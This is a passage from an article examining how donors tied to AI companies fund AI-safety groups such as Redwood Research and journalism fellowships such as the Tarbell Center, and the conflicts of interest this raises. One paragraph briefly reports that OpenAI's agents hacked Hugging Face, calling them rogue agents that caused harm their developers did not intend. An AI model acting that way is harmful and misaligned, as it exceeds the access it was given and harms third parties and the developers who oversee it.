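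This is the same selection process that made Horizon's first recruitment criteria a concern, but with thousands of donors instead of one couple. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls Coefficient Giving the biggest current player among the organisations that could receive the money. Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't know how much these donors would give, since they were individuals.

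He may be right about both, but the renaming makes the question more pressing. The organisation wants to depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, and its AI work is the part most likely to attract donors who own shares in AI companies. Before the renaming, other donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mainly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving could answer much of the concern by publishing what share of its AI fund comes from people with a stake in Anthropic or OpenAI, even without naming them.

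### Redwood and the defence of the warnings

Berger's defence of the work on AI has become more confident. In December 2023 he asked people to weigh the arguments. In an essay two years later, he argued that competing companies will spend too little on safety because they collect the rewards of faster progress at once, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. Economists make the same argument about pollution, and its validity doesn't depend on who pays Berger's salary. It explains why safety might need outside money, but not how great the danger is.

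OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to examine what happened. By September, Berger could point to these events in support of the early bets on AI safety, which he told Smith had "aged really well". The bet on Redwood clearly had, because a leading company needed skills that few people had when Open Philanthropy began to fund them. The attack is also strong evidence that AI agents can do serious harm that their developers did not intend. It is weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, which would require much more to go wrong.

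The old question about money came back within days, when The Next Web put Redwood's funding in a headline, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The grant, from November 2025, was worth reporting because Redwood was judging OpenAI, and Moskovitz, the main donor to Redwood's funder, had moved a valuable block of shares in OpenAI's rival Anthropic into his charity. But OpenAI itself chose Redwood, and the other group studied the same breach, so readers can compare their findings.

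### Journalists paid by the same donors

The donors also supported some journalists who cover AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms for several months. Its hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and NBC News. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, and the Future of Life Institute gave it between $100,000 and $1 million. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

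A Tarbell fellow wrote NBC's October 2025 article on OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics. The Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the article, had helped fund the reporter's fellowship. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding, Tani reported, and NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI apparently did not complain about the reporting itself. NBC should have included the disclosure from the start, because readers had a right to know about the funding.

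Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that a "strict firewall" separated funders from the fellows' work and that Tarbell never assigned stories or suggested angles. People familiar with the arrangements at three of the host organisations told Tani that the fellows answered to the newsroom's editors. Tarbell also refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, a stricter rule than many groups in this dispute have. Crosson also called it "telling" that OpenAI wanted to discredit the reporting instead of answering it, which is partly a fair point about the facts and partly another guess at motive.

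Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. Naina Bajekal, its director of communications, gave the statement. She is a former executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows. Nobody has suggested that she arranged those placements, but critics understandably see the same people recurring across these organisations.

The Washington Examiner tried to show that the funding had affected coverage. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But its examples included chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, biased models, cheating and data centres' energy use. In 2023 critics had accused the same donors of drawing attention away from such harms. The examples do not suggest that the donors were paying for stories about extinction.

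The newspaper also did not compare the fellows with other technology reporters, who write about deepfakes and data centres too. A useful test would be to hide the names on articles by the fellows and by their colleagues at the same outlets, then ask readers to rate the topics and tone. According to Tani, some of the fellows' scoops were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, which is some evidence that the donors did not direct their work.

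Tarbell does choose the subject its fellows cover, and it has a view on that subject. In its fundraising appeal on Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, it argued that newsrooms would otherwise fail to cover AI "with the urgency required". A sceptic might think AI already gets too much urgent coverage. Tarbell says it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", a clearer promise than Open Philanthropy made when it advertised its first policy fellowship. But people who apply to spend months reporting on AI probably tend to think it matters a great deal.

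Newspapers that are losing staff find it hard to refuse such help. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced large layoffs. AI companies also offer newsrooms money through content partnerships, such as OpenAI's with the Washington Post. Tani thought the fellows had done good work, but he advised editors to think carefully before using reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on the story. Semafor itself briefly had a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. When Tani asked a leading thinker on media ethics for an opinion, the person declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.
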